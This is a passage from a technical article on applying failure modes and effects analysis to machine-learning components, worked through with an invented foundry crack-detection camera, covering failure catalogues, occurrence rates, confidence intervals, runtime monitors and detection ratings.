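The practical approach is to record the attack as a cause, keep the severity of the effect, and leave the likelihood to a security analysis. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by attributes including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are more useful to the team than a frequency. Much of the work that followed the 2019 list also turned to security analysis. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) treats the list's intentional failures as candidates for the public catalogue of software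 weaknesses. Microsoft based a guide for rating security flaws on only those failures. It also worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on a catalogue of attacks in 2020, and has since added a taxonomy for AI agents, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

### Ten entries, sorted

In the table, italics mark the column to which the published entry belongs. The other cells complete the row, mostly with invented details.

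| Published entry | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels for training data (Humbatova and colleagues) | *Annotators labelled cyclists as pedestrians* | Detector reports a cyclist as a pedestrian | Car expects a slower road user and pulls out |
| Overfitting (Lin and Zhang) | *Model relies on incidental details of the training photographs* | Model outputs "not cracked" for cracks in a new type of casting | Cracked casting stays on the line |
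| Domain mismatch (Abrecht and colleagues) | *Training images come from a different camera* | Detector places cars too far away | Car brakes late |
| Distributional shifts (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | *Lava has moved since training* | Program chooses a path through the lava | Program does not reach its goal |
| Common corruption (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | *Fog in the image* | Detector misses a pedestrian | Car does not brake |
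| Evasion (Vassilev and colleagues) | *Attacker sticks a patch on a stop sign* | Detector misses the sign | Car does not stop |
| Partial function (Campean and colleagues) | Dirt covers part of the sign | *System reports a limit of 30 instead of 80* | Car brakes harshly |
| Exceeding function (Campean and colleagues) | Camera is mounted at the wrong angle | *System overestimates the distance to the sign* | Car slows down too late |
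| Hallucination (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*) | Chatbot answers without looking up the fare rules | *Chatbot states a rule that does not exist* | Customer buys the wrong ticket |
| Side effects (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Reward depends only on moving a box | Robot chooses a path through a vase | *Vase breaks* |

Six of the ten are causes. Some other entries fit none of the three columns. "Incomplete testing" describes a poor detection control. "Incomprehensibility", Abrecht and colleagues' concern that people cannot follow how a network reaches its answer, partly describes one too.

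### Trimming a catalogue to one component

A team that pastes in all the catalogues gets hundreds of rows and reads none of them properly. For the casting camera, it could cut them down as follows:

1. Check the scope. Abrecht and colleagues exclude models that give a single answer for a whole image, which is exactly what the casting model does. Their concerns about data still make sense there, but instability from one video frame to the next does not.
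2. Strike out entries for techniques that the component does not use. The casting model does not learn from rewards, so "reward hacking" and "side effects" go. Of the 12 rows in the AI-FMEA table, eight concern generated text, reasoning or agents. That leaves drift, brittleness (large changes in the output after small changes in the input), miscalibration and failures of tools or the environment.
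3. Move entries that do not affect the function. An attacker who copies the model harms its owner, but the line still removes cracked castings. That entry belongs in the security analysis.
4. Rewrite what is left with concrete objects, outputs and numbers.
5. Merge duplicates and split rows that are too broad. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a handy rule for grouping incidents: they belong to different failure modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. It also warns against vague labels such as "poor performance".

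The team should note why it struck out each entry, because the reason may stop applying. For example, a team that uses no downloaded models can reasonably drop supply-chain attacks, but that reason no longer holds once a developer downloads one.

### Signs that the list is incomplete

None of the catalogues is complete. Siva Kumar and colleagues call theirs a "living document", and NIST presents its taxonomy as a starting point. Humbatova and colleagues sorted their material in six rounds and stopped when a round produced no new groups. That last round still yielded 13 new types of fault from 48 relevant items, and the interviews then added another 27. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the forum posts or code. A team that draws on a single source, such as its own bug tracker, should expect similar gaps. On the casting line, the team should also interview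 the inspectors and the people who clean the camera.

The most direct check is to assign every error from testing to a row. An error that fits nowhere means that a row is missing. The errors that do fit also carry information, through a standard formula in statistics known as the Good–Turing estimate:

P(next error is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / n

Here n is the number of errors so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The casting model missed 20 cracks in the test. Suppose seven lay in shadow, five beside a drilled hole and four across a scratch, and the other four were each of a different kind. Then n₁ / n = 4 / 20 = 0.2, so about one in five further misses would be of a kind the team has not yet seen. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 errors, and it holds only while new castings resemble those in the test, so it does not account for a new lamp or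 the worker with the paint.

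## Rating occurrence: from test errors to a failure rate

For hardware, a team can often base the occurrence rating on a published failure rate or on repair records. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, worked out such rates from German vehicle inspections. They found 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ braking defects per car per hour in cars under three years old and about three times that, 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, in cars over nine years old.

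A trained model does not wear out, and it gives the same answer each time it sees the same photograph, so the randomness in its failures comes from which castings come down the line. (Language models that choose their words partly at random are an exception, because they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.) The team therefore needs to know how often the model fails on each kind of input and how common each kind is in use.

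### Weighting errors by use

The kinds of input and their shares make up the operational profile. The probability of failure is again a sum over inputs, now grouped by kind:

p = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … = Σ wᵢeᵢ

- p is the probability that the model fails on the next input.
- wᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i. The shares add up to 1.
- eᵢ is the model's error rate on inputs of that kind.

For cracked castings, p = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.009 + 0.011 = 0.02. Hairline cracks are a tenth of all cracks but account for more than half of the misses.

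The test contained open and hairline cracks in the same proportion as the line, so the plain miss rate was also 2%. If the developers had tested 500 castings of each kind, they would have expected 5 + 55 = 60 misses in 1,000, or 6%, which is three times the rate on the line. Such mismatches are common. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that developers normally collect balanced data because they want the model to perform well in every category.

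Software engineers have long treated reliability as depending on use. The standard definition is the probability of operating without failure for a stated time in a stated environment, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it. For a language model, the environment includes the mix of tasks. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 80% like those in the first test and 20% like those in the second would get right answers about 84% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%. Both mixes are illustrative rather than measured, as were those in the original evaluation.

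The shares are often harder to obtain than the error rates. The team can find the share of oily castings by looking through photographs, but the camera misses some hairline cracks, so finding the share with cracks requires magnetic-particle tests on a random sample of all castings. If 1 casting in 100 is cracked, the team would have to test about 10,000 castings to find 100 cracked ones.

### Per demand and per hour

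The 2% is a probability per demand, the chance of failure each time the component has to act. Hardware failure rates are usually per hour. The conversion is simple:

failures per hour = p × demands per hour

If the line runs 20 hours a day, it carries 5 cracked castings an hour, so the model misses 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 an hour. A faster conveyor would raise the hourly rate even if the model missed the same fraction of cracked castings. The criticality formula in MIL-STD-1629A can use cycles instead of hours, so a team can also enter a probability per demand directly.

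The first step is to decide what counts as one demand. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out its planned manoeuvre. They count each decision as one demand, rather than each camera or sensor reading that goes into it.

The conversion can go badly wrong. Richter and colleagues take a pedestrian detector with an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of video, and calculate:

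λ = −ln(0.9916) / 267 s ≈ 0.114 per hour

This would be correct for a part with a 99.16% chance of surviving all 267 seconds. But if the accuracy refers to individual frames, about 67 frames were wrong in that time, or roughly 900 an hour. The two results differ by a factor of about 8,000, which is the number of frames. The 900 an hour is not a rate of dangerous failures, because wrong frames often come in runs and tracking software can bridge short gaps.

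### Two ratings for the same model

Suppose the foundry's customer uses this invented scale:

| Occurrence rating | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 1 in 10 |
| 9 | At least 1 in 20 |
| 8 | At least 1 in 50 |
| 7 | At least 1 in 100 |
| 6 | At least 1 in 500 |
| 5 | At least 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | At least 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Rarer |

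The model misses two cracked castings a day. That is 1 in 50 cracked castings, which gets an occurrence rating of 8, but only 1 in 5,000 of all castings made, which gets a 4 and so halves the RPN.

Both figures are correct. Misses per cracked casting are useful for comparing two models. Misses per casting made also depend on the foundry, and double if twice as many of its castings are cracked. For a row about danger to drivers, misses per casting made makes more sense, because it describes what leaves the factory and can be compared with the rows for other parts. The team should write the denominator in the cell and use the same one throughout the worksheet.

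Ranking systems by the number of failures can give the opposite order from ranking them by failure rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* covers the occasions when cars left autonomous mode during two years of test drives in California. Waymo had 224 of these and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

Splitting rows can also make a failure mode look rarer than it is. Strictly, the occurrence rating belongs to the cause, so the team might sort the 20 missed cracks by cause. If shadow caused seven of them, it accounts for 0.7 misses a day, or about 1 in 14,000 castings made, and its row gets a 3. With enough causes, every row gets a low rating, although the line still lets through two cracked castings a day. The team should keep the total for the failure mode next to the separate ratings.

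### How much a test result can support

Another 1,000 cracked castings would probably not give exactly 20 misses. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. Statisticians construct it so that, over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true rate. The exact binomial method gives:

| Castings | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
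| All cracks | 20 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| Open cracks | 9 in 900 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Hairline cracks | 11 in 100 | 11% | 5.6% to 18.8% |

The interval for all cracks spans ratings 7 and 8 when the failure rate is calculated per cracked casting, but both ends rate 4 when it is calculated per casting made. In this example, the choice of denominator matters much more than the sampling error. The intervals don't account for wrong labels or a new lamp above the conveyor, because neither arises from the random choice of test castings.

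A test with no misses does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". If the team tests 300 oily cracked castings and the model catches them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. To support a claim of at most 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 such castings without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

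The rule holds only if:

- the test castings are a random sample of the castings that the row covers
- one result does not make the next more or less likely
- the model stays the same throughout
- every miss would come to light.

The production record usually fails the last condition. A cracked casting may break years later or never be returned to the foundry, so a month without complaints can't be counted as 300,000 successes.

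It is also useful to record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm, because the type affects the statistics. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few prior beliefs about the software and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities that fit them. In one of their examples, a safety monitor fails once after 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If misses and false alarms are counted separately, the assessor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. A calculation that combines the two gives about a thousandth of that number, which is dangerously optimistic. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of further correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

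### Trials that are not independent

Suppose a team has ten video clips, each with 300 frames of one pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 frames. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. But consecutive frames are almost the same picture, so a detector that finds the pedestrian in one frame will probably find them in the next. If it finds the pedestrian in either every frame of a clip or none, the test consists of ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

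Most cases lie in between. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip (0 if independent, 1 if always the same). Even with ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000 / 30.9 ≈ 97 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%. A team cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, so a cautious team counts each clip as one trial. The same caution applies to castings, because a worn mould can put nearly the same crack into dozens of them.

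Salako and Muhammad calculated that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may just mean that easy conditions have lasted a long time.

Clustering also widens the error bars on field data. In the California records, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Its rate appeared to fall slightly over the two years, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* could no longer distinguish the trend from zero after allowing for the extra variation.

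### When the castings or the model change

Suppose the foundry switches to a new alloy. It still makes 100 cracked castings a day, but hairline cracks now make up 40% of them instead of 10%:

p = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.05

The model now misses five cracked castings a day, although the model itself has not changed. The occurrence rating rises from 8 to 9 if failures are counted per cracked casting, or from 4 to 5 if they are counted per casting made. The estimate also becomes less certain, because it now depends mostly on the 100 hairline cracks in the test. If the miss rate for open cracks is 1%, the interval for hairline cracks gives a range of about three to eight misses a day. The next test should therefore include more hairline cracks.

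Retraining has the opposite effect on the formula. The shares wᵢ stay the same, but the error rates eᵢ have to be measured again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats retraining as a repair, after which engineers have to retest the affected parts. A model that has learned to detect cracks under oil may have become worse at detecting cracks in shadow. The team can rerun the test on the 1,000 photographs in minutes, but the results are valid only if none of the photographs have been added to the training data.

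Experience from the line is harder to carry over. Salako and Muhammad mention statistical methods that use evidence from before a change, but some of these assume the change was an improvement. Without an argument for that, the count restarts at zero. If the developers retrain the casting model every week, each version meets only about 700 cracked castings. Even if inspectors checked all of them and found no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3/700, or about 0.4%.

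### Combining profiles with robustness tests

A model can be right about a test photograph and wrong about one that differs by a few barely visible specks. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine the profile with robustness tests, which try out small changes to the input:

1. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. They estimate from operational data how often inputs fall into each cell.
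3. They generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share and add up the results, which is the profile formula with cells as the kinds of input.

The combined estimate can differ a lot from the test error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the model got 8.5% of the test images wrong, but the combined estimate was 23.4%. For a simple set of points on a plane, the test error was 1.8% and the estimate was 0.5%.

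These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for images Zhao and colleagues compressed the data and examined only the most heavily used cells. If a cell contains no labelled data, they take the model's own majority answer as the right one, so the cell counts as correct even if the model is consistently wrong there. They also assume all inputs within a cell are equally likely. A team should check that changes of this kind occur in use before entering 23.4% in a worksheet.

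*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to sampled regions and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that reads traffic signs. The team also trained the robot's detector on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. The detector's average precision, a common score for detectors, then fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can cancel out the gain in reliability.

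Later methods group inputs into broader categories that engineers can name. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides driving into situations by weather and time of day, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The detector found 65% of the people in a large set of street scenes, and also 65% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%. The overall average hides both the poor result and the lack of data, so fog at dawn or dusk needs its own row. Correct sorting also matters, because the result for the fog category improved when Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned clear-day cases to it.

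*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the profile to workflows in which several language models work together and allows for uncertainty about the shares themselves. If m of M logged inputs are of a given kind, the underlying statistical model puts the expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. For a log of 50 cracked castings, 5 of them with hairline cracks, and s = 2, the range is 9.6% to 13.5%. The casting model's miss rate would then be between 1.96% and 2.35%, before accounting for chance variation in the log and the test.

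### Bit errors in AI chips

The chip that runs the model does have a physical failure rate. A particle from cosmic radiation can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, and a manufacturing defect can make a circuit calculate wrongly. Engineers can measure how often particles flip bits by placing chips in a particle beam. They give the rate in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation).

The consequences depend on which bit flips. Suppose a model parameter is 0.5, stored in the common 32-bit number format. A flip in the last bit changes it by 0.00000006, which will almost never affect an answer. A flip in the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can make the outputs useless.

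The criticality formula works here. Suppose the memory holding the casting model's parameters has 1,000 FIT of uncorrected bit flips, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 2% of these flips make the model miss cracks. The failure rate is then 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in about 5,700 years of continuous operation. For one camera, this hardly matters next to 0.1 ordinary misses an hour. But if a million cars had the same rate of failures from bit flips and all drove at once, there would be one such failure every 50 hours on average.

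Bit errors need their own rows because they behave differently from learned errors. If a bit flip affects an intermediate result, a second run on the same photograph usually gives the right answer, whereas a learned error comes back every time. If it affects a parameter, the damage lasts until the computer reloads the model, and the line might repeatedly miss cracks until then. Error-correcting memory and regular checks of the parameters against a stored checksum are suitable controls, but neither helps against learned errors.

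### Numbers or verbal ratings

Some teams skip the calculation and choose between words such as "frequent" and "unlikely". MIL-STD-1629A allowed this where no failure rate was available, and VDA finds no reliable failure probabilities for software. The ML FMEA, a template for the development process, has rating scales tailored to machine learning. The best argument for verbal ratings is that a figure such as 2.0% looks precise even when somebody guessed the shares used to calculate it. A rough order is also often enough to rank the rows.

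But with "unlikely", it is unclear whether the team means cracked castings or all castings, and two engineers may understand it differently. The team would probably also leave the word in the worksheet when the misses rise from two a day to five. VDA's remark concerns software in general, whereas a learned component usually comes with hundreds or thousands of test results that the team can reproduce overnight. The bands of an occurrence scale are broad, so the estimate need not be very accurate.

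A number is better if the team can say where its figures for the share of each kind of input come from and has enough test cases for the important kinds. For a new product with no record of use, a verbal rating better reflects what the team knows, as long as the team replaces it once data arrive. In either case, the team should record the basis for the rating in the cell. For the casting camera, the entry could read: "O = 4. Two misses per 10,000 castings made (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). Model version 3; hairline cracks 10% of all cracks in March. Review after retraining or if hairline cracks exceed 30%."

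## Rating detection: failures that give no sign

The occurrence rating covers every missed crack, including those somebody catches later. The detection rating (D) has to account for those catches. A missed crack is a silent failure, so something other than the model's answer has to reveal it.

### Three meanings of D

Published scales use D to rate different things. In design FMEA, it usually rates the chance of finding a weakness before release. The scale in *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) assigns a 1 if a realistic product test controls the weakness, a 7 or 8 if only design analysis does, and a 9 or 10 if there is no apparent way to detect it. The AIAG and VDA handbook also rates test methods. In its published corrections (AIAG, 2020), D = 7 means a new, unproven test that still leaves time to modify the production tools.

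A scale from Accendo Reliability (2018) rates detection in service instead. It gives a 10 if nobody can detect the failure in use and an 8 if an unplanned inspection will most likely find it. In other analyses, detection depends on a person later in the process. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), for example, considers a case where the model misses a tumour and no experienced specialist reviews the images before treatment.

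For missed hairline cracks, severity is 10 and occurrence is 4, because the model misses 1.1 of them in 10,000 castings made. The RPN then depends almost entirely on which meaning the team has in mind:

| What D rates | On the casting line | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the weakness before release | The test included 100 hairline cracks and revealed 11 misses | 1 | 40 |
| Noticing the wrong output in use | The line has no monitor yet | 10 | 400 |
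| A person catching the casting later | The mechanic who fits the brake rarely sees such a narrow crack | 9 | 360 |

A test reveals a weakness if the model gets at least one example wrong. For n independent examples and a miss rate of e, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.11 and n = 100, it is more than 99.99%. If the test had contained only five oily cracked castings and the model's miss rate on such castings were 10%, the chance of finding that weakness would have been 41%.

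For a mechanical part, a low D before release is usually good news, since the engineers can redesign the part. The foundry, though, may know about the 11% and use the model anyway because it has nothing better. D = 1 is then correct, but it doesn't cover the cracks that get through once the model is in use. The team should keep detection before release and detection in use in separate columns.

### FMEA-MSR

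The handbook's supplement for monitoring and system response, FMEA-MSR, already makes this separation. According to *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)*, a help page from the software vendor ReliaSoft, occurrence and detection ratings apply before release, and frequency (F) and monitoring (M) ratings replace them in operation. F rates how often the cause arises in customer use, and M rates how likely the system is to detect it. SAE International (2021) added the same two ratings to its FMEA standard, J1739.

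Relyence, another software vendor, gives tyre-pressure monitoring as a typical use of FMEA-MSR. A nail lets air out of the tyre (cause), a sensor detects the loss (monitoring), a lamp lights (response), and the driver stops before the tyre fails (mitigated effect). Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* adds that the end user may be the one who detects the fault, and that a design with no monitoring or response needs no FMEA-MSR.

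M rates the response as well as the detection. AIAG's corrections set M at 10 if there is no monitor, or if monitoring and response together take longer than the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event occurs if no safety mechanism acts. In the braking case that Salay and colleagues analysed, 1.4 seconds of missed frames were enough for a collision. A monitor that needed two seconds of video would get M = 10 there, however accurate it was.

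At the other end of the scale, Ansys notes that M = 1 can make the priority depend on the severity of the mitigated effect instead of the original one. On the casting line, the rated effect would change from a cracked brake in a car (S = 10) to a scrapped casting, so M = 1 needs very good evidence.

FMEA-MSR suits runtime monitors because it has a place for the alarm, the response and the time limit, and because a silent failure without a monitor automatically gets the worst rating. But VDA points out that, like FMEA, it covers only known states, and that it does not change how often failures occur.

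For hardware, engineers often express the quality of a monitor as diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures it detects. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* relates coverage to the faults the safety mechanisms can handle. *DPN* (2020) gives the example of a brake warning contact with 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. Monitoring with 90% coverage leaves 1 of these undetected, and redundancy with 50% coverage leaves 5. If the monitor also fails, the other 9 go unnoticed too, so *DPN* compares monitors with failure rates of 1, 10 and 10,000 per billion hours.

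A monitor that detects a broken wire today will normally detect one tomorrow. For a learned component, coverage also depends on which inputs arrive.

### How monitors work and where they fail

Most monitors for classifiers calculate a score g(x) for each input x and let the output through only if

g(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the score.

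The simplest method uses the model's confidence. A classifier calculates a number for each class, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into positive values that add up to 1. If the casting model calculates 2.0 for "not cracked" and 0.5 for "cracked", softmax gives 0.82 and 0.18. With τ = 0.9, the monitor flags the casting because 0.82 is below the threshold.

A confidence monitor fails when the model is confident and wrong. If a crack is too narrow to show in the photograph, the photograph looks like one of a sound casting, and the model's confidence is likely to be just as high. Rounding can also spoil the confidence score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that computers often rounded high confidence values to exactly 1, so the monitor could no longer rank them. For one network on the image collection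 CIFAR-10, the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one was 95% in 64-bit arithmetic but 86% in the usual 32-bit format.

An ensemble consists of several models trained separately, and the monitor flags inputs on which they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout is a variation that takes less computation, running one network many times with random parts switched off. Both methods work only if the models make different errors. Five models trained on the same photographs will probably agree about a crack that the camera cannot resolve.

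Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, often by comparing values inside the network. They would be a natural choice for detecting a new lamp above the conveyor. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes how these detectors reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong. The hairline cracks in the test are an example of the second error, since the training photographs may well include many similar castings.

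A plausibility check compares the output with other information available to the system. If the radar output shows an object 15 metres ahead and the camera model's output shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The check can also test the output against a rule, such as the limits on a pedestrian's height that Salay and Czarnecki proposed. A second sensor helps most when the conditions that disturb it differ from those that disturb the first. On the casting line, an electrical probe that reacts to cracks could find some that no photograph shows, whereas a second camera under the same lamp would add much less.

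Human review can catch errors of any kind, but only in the cases that reach the reviewer. Too many alarms make review less effective, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that flagged findings from AI agents can overwhelm reviewers. What the reviewer sees also matters, because an inspector who sees only the photograph is no more likely than the model to find a crack that the photograph doesn't show.

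### What comparative tests found

Until the early 2020s, researchers mostly compared a new monitor with others of its own type. Jaeger and colleagues compared the main types on the same six image collections, using two kinds of network. The tests covered familiar data and several kinds of shift, including corrupted images, new subclasses (such as a breed of ape absent from the training data) and entirely new classes.

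Their main measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among the outputs that the monitor lets through, averaged over all thresholds. They multiplied it by 1,000, and lower is better. These are some of the results for a convolutional network, a common type of image model, on a collection of biomedical images called CAMELYON:

| Monitor | Familiar data | After a shift |
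|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 10.1 | 143 |
| Softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout | 6.93 | 151 |
| ConfidNet (an added part that learns to predict confidence) | 5.04 | 132 |
| DeepGamblers (training that teaches the model to hold back) | 4.08 | 218 |

DeepGamblers was the best of the four on familiar data and the worst after the shift. ConfidNet beat plain softmax in both columns, but did much worse on familiar photographs from wildlife cameras (143 against 62.3). Jaeger and colleagues concluded that none of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Detectors designed to find unfamiliar inputs did best only when the new images had nothing to do with the task, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier.

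The rise in AURC from 10.1 to 143 combines the monitor's decline with the network's higher error rate after a shift. A combined measure is sensible for choosing a complete system, but a worksheet needs the two effects separately, with the network's errors rated under occurrence and the monitor's decline under detection.

Guérin and colleagues asked whether a good out-of-distribution detector is also good at catching errors. They tested six monitors in 54 scenarios, combining two networks with three image collections, each paired with nine sets of unusual images. Of each nine sets, three had new kinds of object, three had changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three had adversarial attacks. They found that very good results at recognising unusual images can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results does not identify the one that best catches errors.

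In their brightness example, a network classified 93.7% of images correctly at one brightness level and 80.4% at the next, brighter level. With 1,000 images at each level, even a detector that recognised every brighter image would flag 804 that the network had classified correctly, so about four out of five alarms would be false. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, and miss the other 63 because those images look normal.

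Later work has largely accepted this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a paper on choosing thresholds, counts a monitor as right if it rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to aircraft that use cameras to help them land.

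For the same application, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which asks for monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation" in between. It proposes discarding an output if the network's internal values lack the features that the final calculation normally relies on. This could detect a confident answer produced without those features, but probably not a case where the features are present and the network still calculates the wrong answer from them.

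Teams can't take a detection rating (D) directly from these studies, because AURC averages over all thresholds, whereas a monitor in use has one, and the test images showed animals and house numbers. They can use the same test method, which is to run the monitor on the model's actual errors and repeat the test under shifts that are likely in use.

### A monitor on the casting line

Suppose the foundry adds a confidence monitor. The developers choose the threshold on other photographs and then run the monitor on the 20 cracks that the model missed in the test:

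| | Open cracks | Hairline cracks | All cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the model | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 9% | 40% |

In a separate test, the monitor also flags 3% of sound castings. The line makes 9,900 sound castings a day, so the monitor raises 297 false alarms a day and catches 0.8 cracks a day that would otherwise be missed. If an inspector spends two minutes on each flagged casting, the work takes about ten hours a day and finds a crack on most days. A lower threshold would reduce the work and let more cracks through.

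The overall catch rate depends on the mix of cracks, just as the miss rate does:

c = Σ wᵢeᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢeᵢ

Here wᵢ and eᵢ are the shares and miss rates from the occurrence estimate, and cᵢ is the fraction of misses of kind i that the monitor catches.

When hairline cracks make up 10%, c = (0.009 × 7/9 + 0.011 × 1/11) / 0.02 = 0.008 / 0.02 = 40%. After the switch to the new alloy, they make up 40%, and c = (0.006 × 7/9 + 0.044 × 1/11) / 0.05 ≈ 17%, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed.

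The number of cracks that escape both the model and the monitor rises from 1.2 to 4.1 a day. The number the monitor catches rises from 0.8 to just 0.87 a day, so anyone who watched only the confirmed alarms would conclude that nothing had happened.

### Why D and O move together

The shares wᵢ and the miss rates eᵢ appear in both the occurrence estimate and the catch rate, so the two ratings are not independent. To put numbers on this, suppose the foundry uses the following invented scale for detection in use:

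| Detection rating | Share of failures caught in time |
|---|---|
| 10 | Less than 5%, or unknown |
| 9 | At least 5% |
| 8 | At least 20% |
| 7 | At least 35% |
| 6 | At least 50% |
| 5 | At least 70% |
| 4 | At least 80% |
| 3 | At least 90% |
| 2 | At least 99% |
| 1 | At least 99.9% |

Before the new alloy, a single row for all cracks has S = 10, O = 4 and D = 7, for an RPN of 280. Afterwards, O rises to 5 and D to 9, which raises the RPN to 450. A team that updated only the occurrence rating would get 350.

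The link can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose the developers retrain the original model, with the old alloy, and it now detects the seven open cracks that the monitor used to flag. The model misses 13 cracks in 1,000 instead of 20, and the monitor catches one of the 13, or 8%. Twelve cracks still escape, but O stays at 4 and D rises from 7 to 9, so the RPN goes up from 280 to 360.

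Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this conflict. ConfidNet was better than Monte Carlo dropout at telling right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 and the related collection CIFAR-100, but dropout made the network more accurate. Dropout had the better AURC, which combines the two effects, on both collections. For the same reason, the foundry should write the number of escaped failures next to O and D, and use it to compare versions of the system.

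### Rating D from measured catch rates

A team with a monitor and a labelled test set can rate detection in use as follows:

1. Define a catch, including the response and the time limit. On the casting line, the monitor flags the casting and a gate diverts it before it reaches the shipping crate. An alarm after that does not count.
2. Fix the model version and the threshold. The team must not choose the threshold on the same errors that it uses to measure the catch rate, or the result will be too good.
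3. Collect errors that the model really makes. Unusual photographs are useful only if the model gets them wrong.
4. Count the catches separately for each kind of input. If a kind has no errors in the test, its catch rate is unknown and D is 10.
5. Count the false alarms and check that the reviewers can handle them. If they can examine only half the flagged castings, the catch rate falls by about half.
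6. Multiply by the reviewers' own success rate. If the inspector finds 80% of the cracks in flagged castings, the overall catch rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and D is 8 instead of 7.
7. Use the lower end of the confidence interval. For open cracks, 7 catches out of 9 give a 95% interval of 40% to 97%, so D = 7. For hairline cracks, 1 out of 11 gives 0.2% to 41%, so D = 10. These ratings are for the monitor alone, and step 6 can only make them worse.
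8. Recalculate the combined rate with the formula above whenever the mix of inputs changes. After a change of model, camera or threshold, measure the catch rates again.

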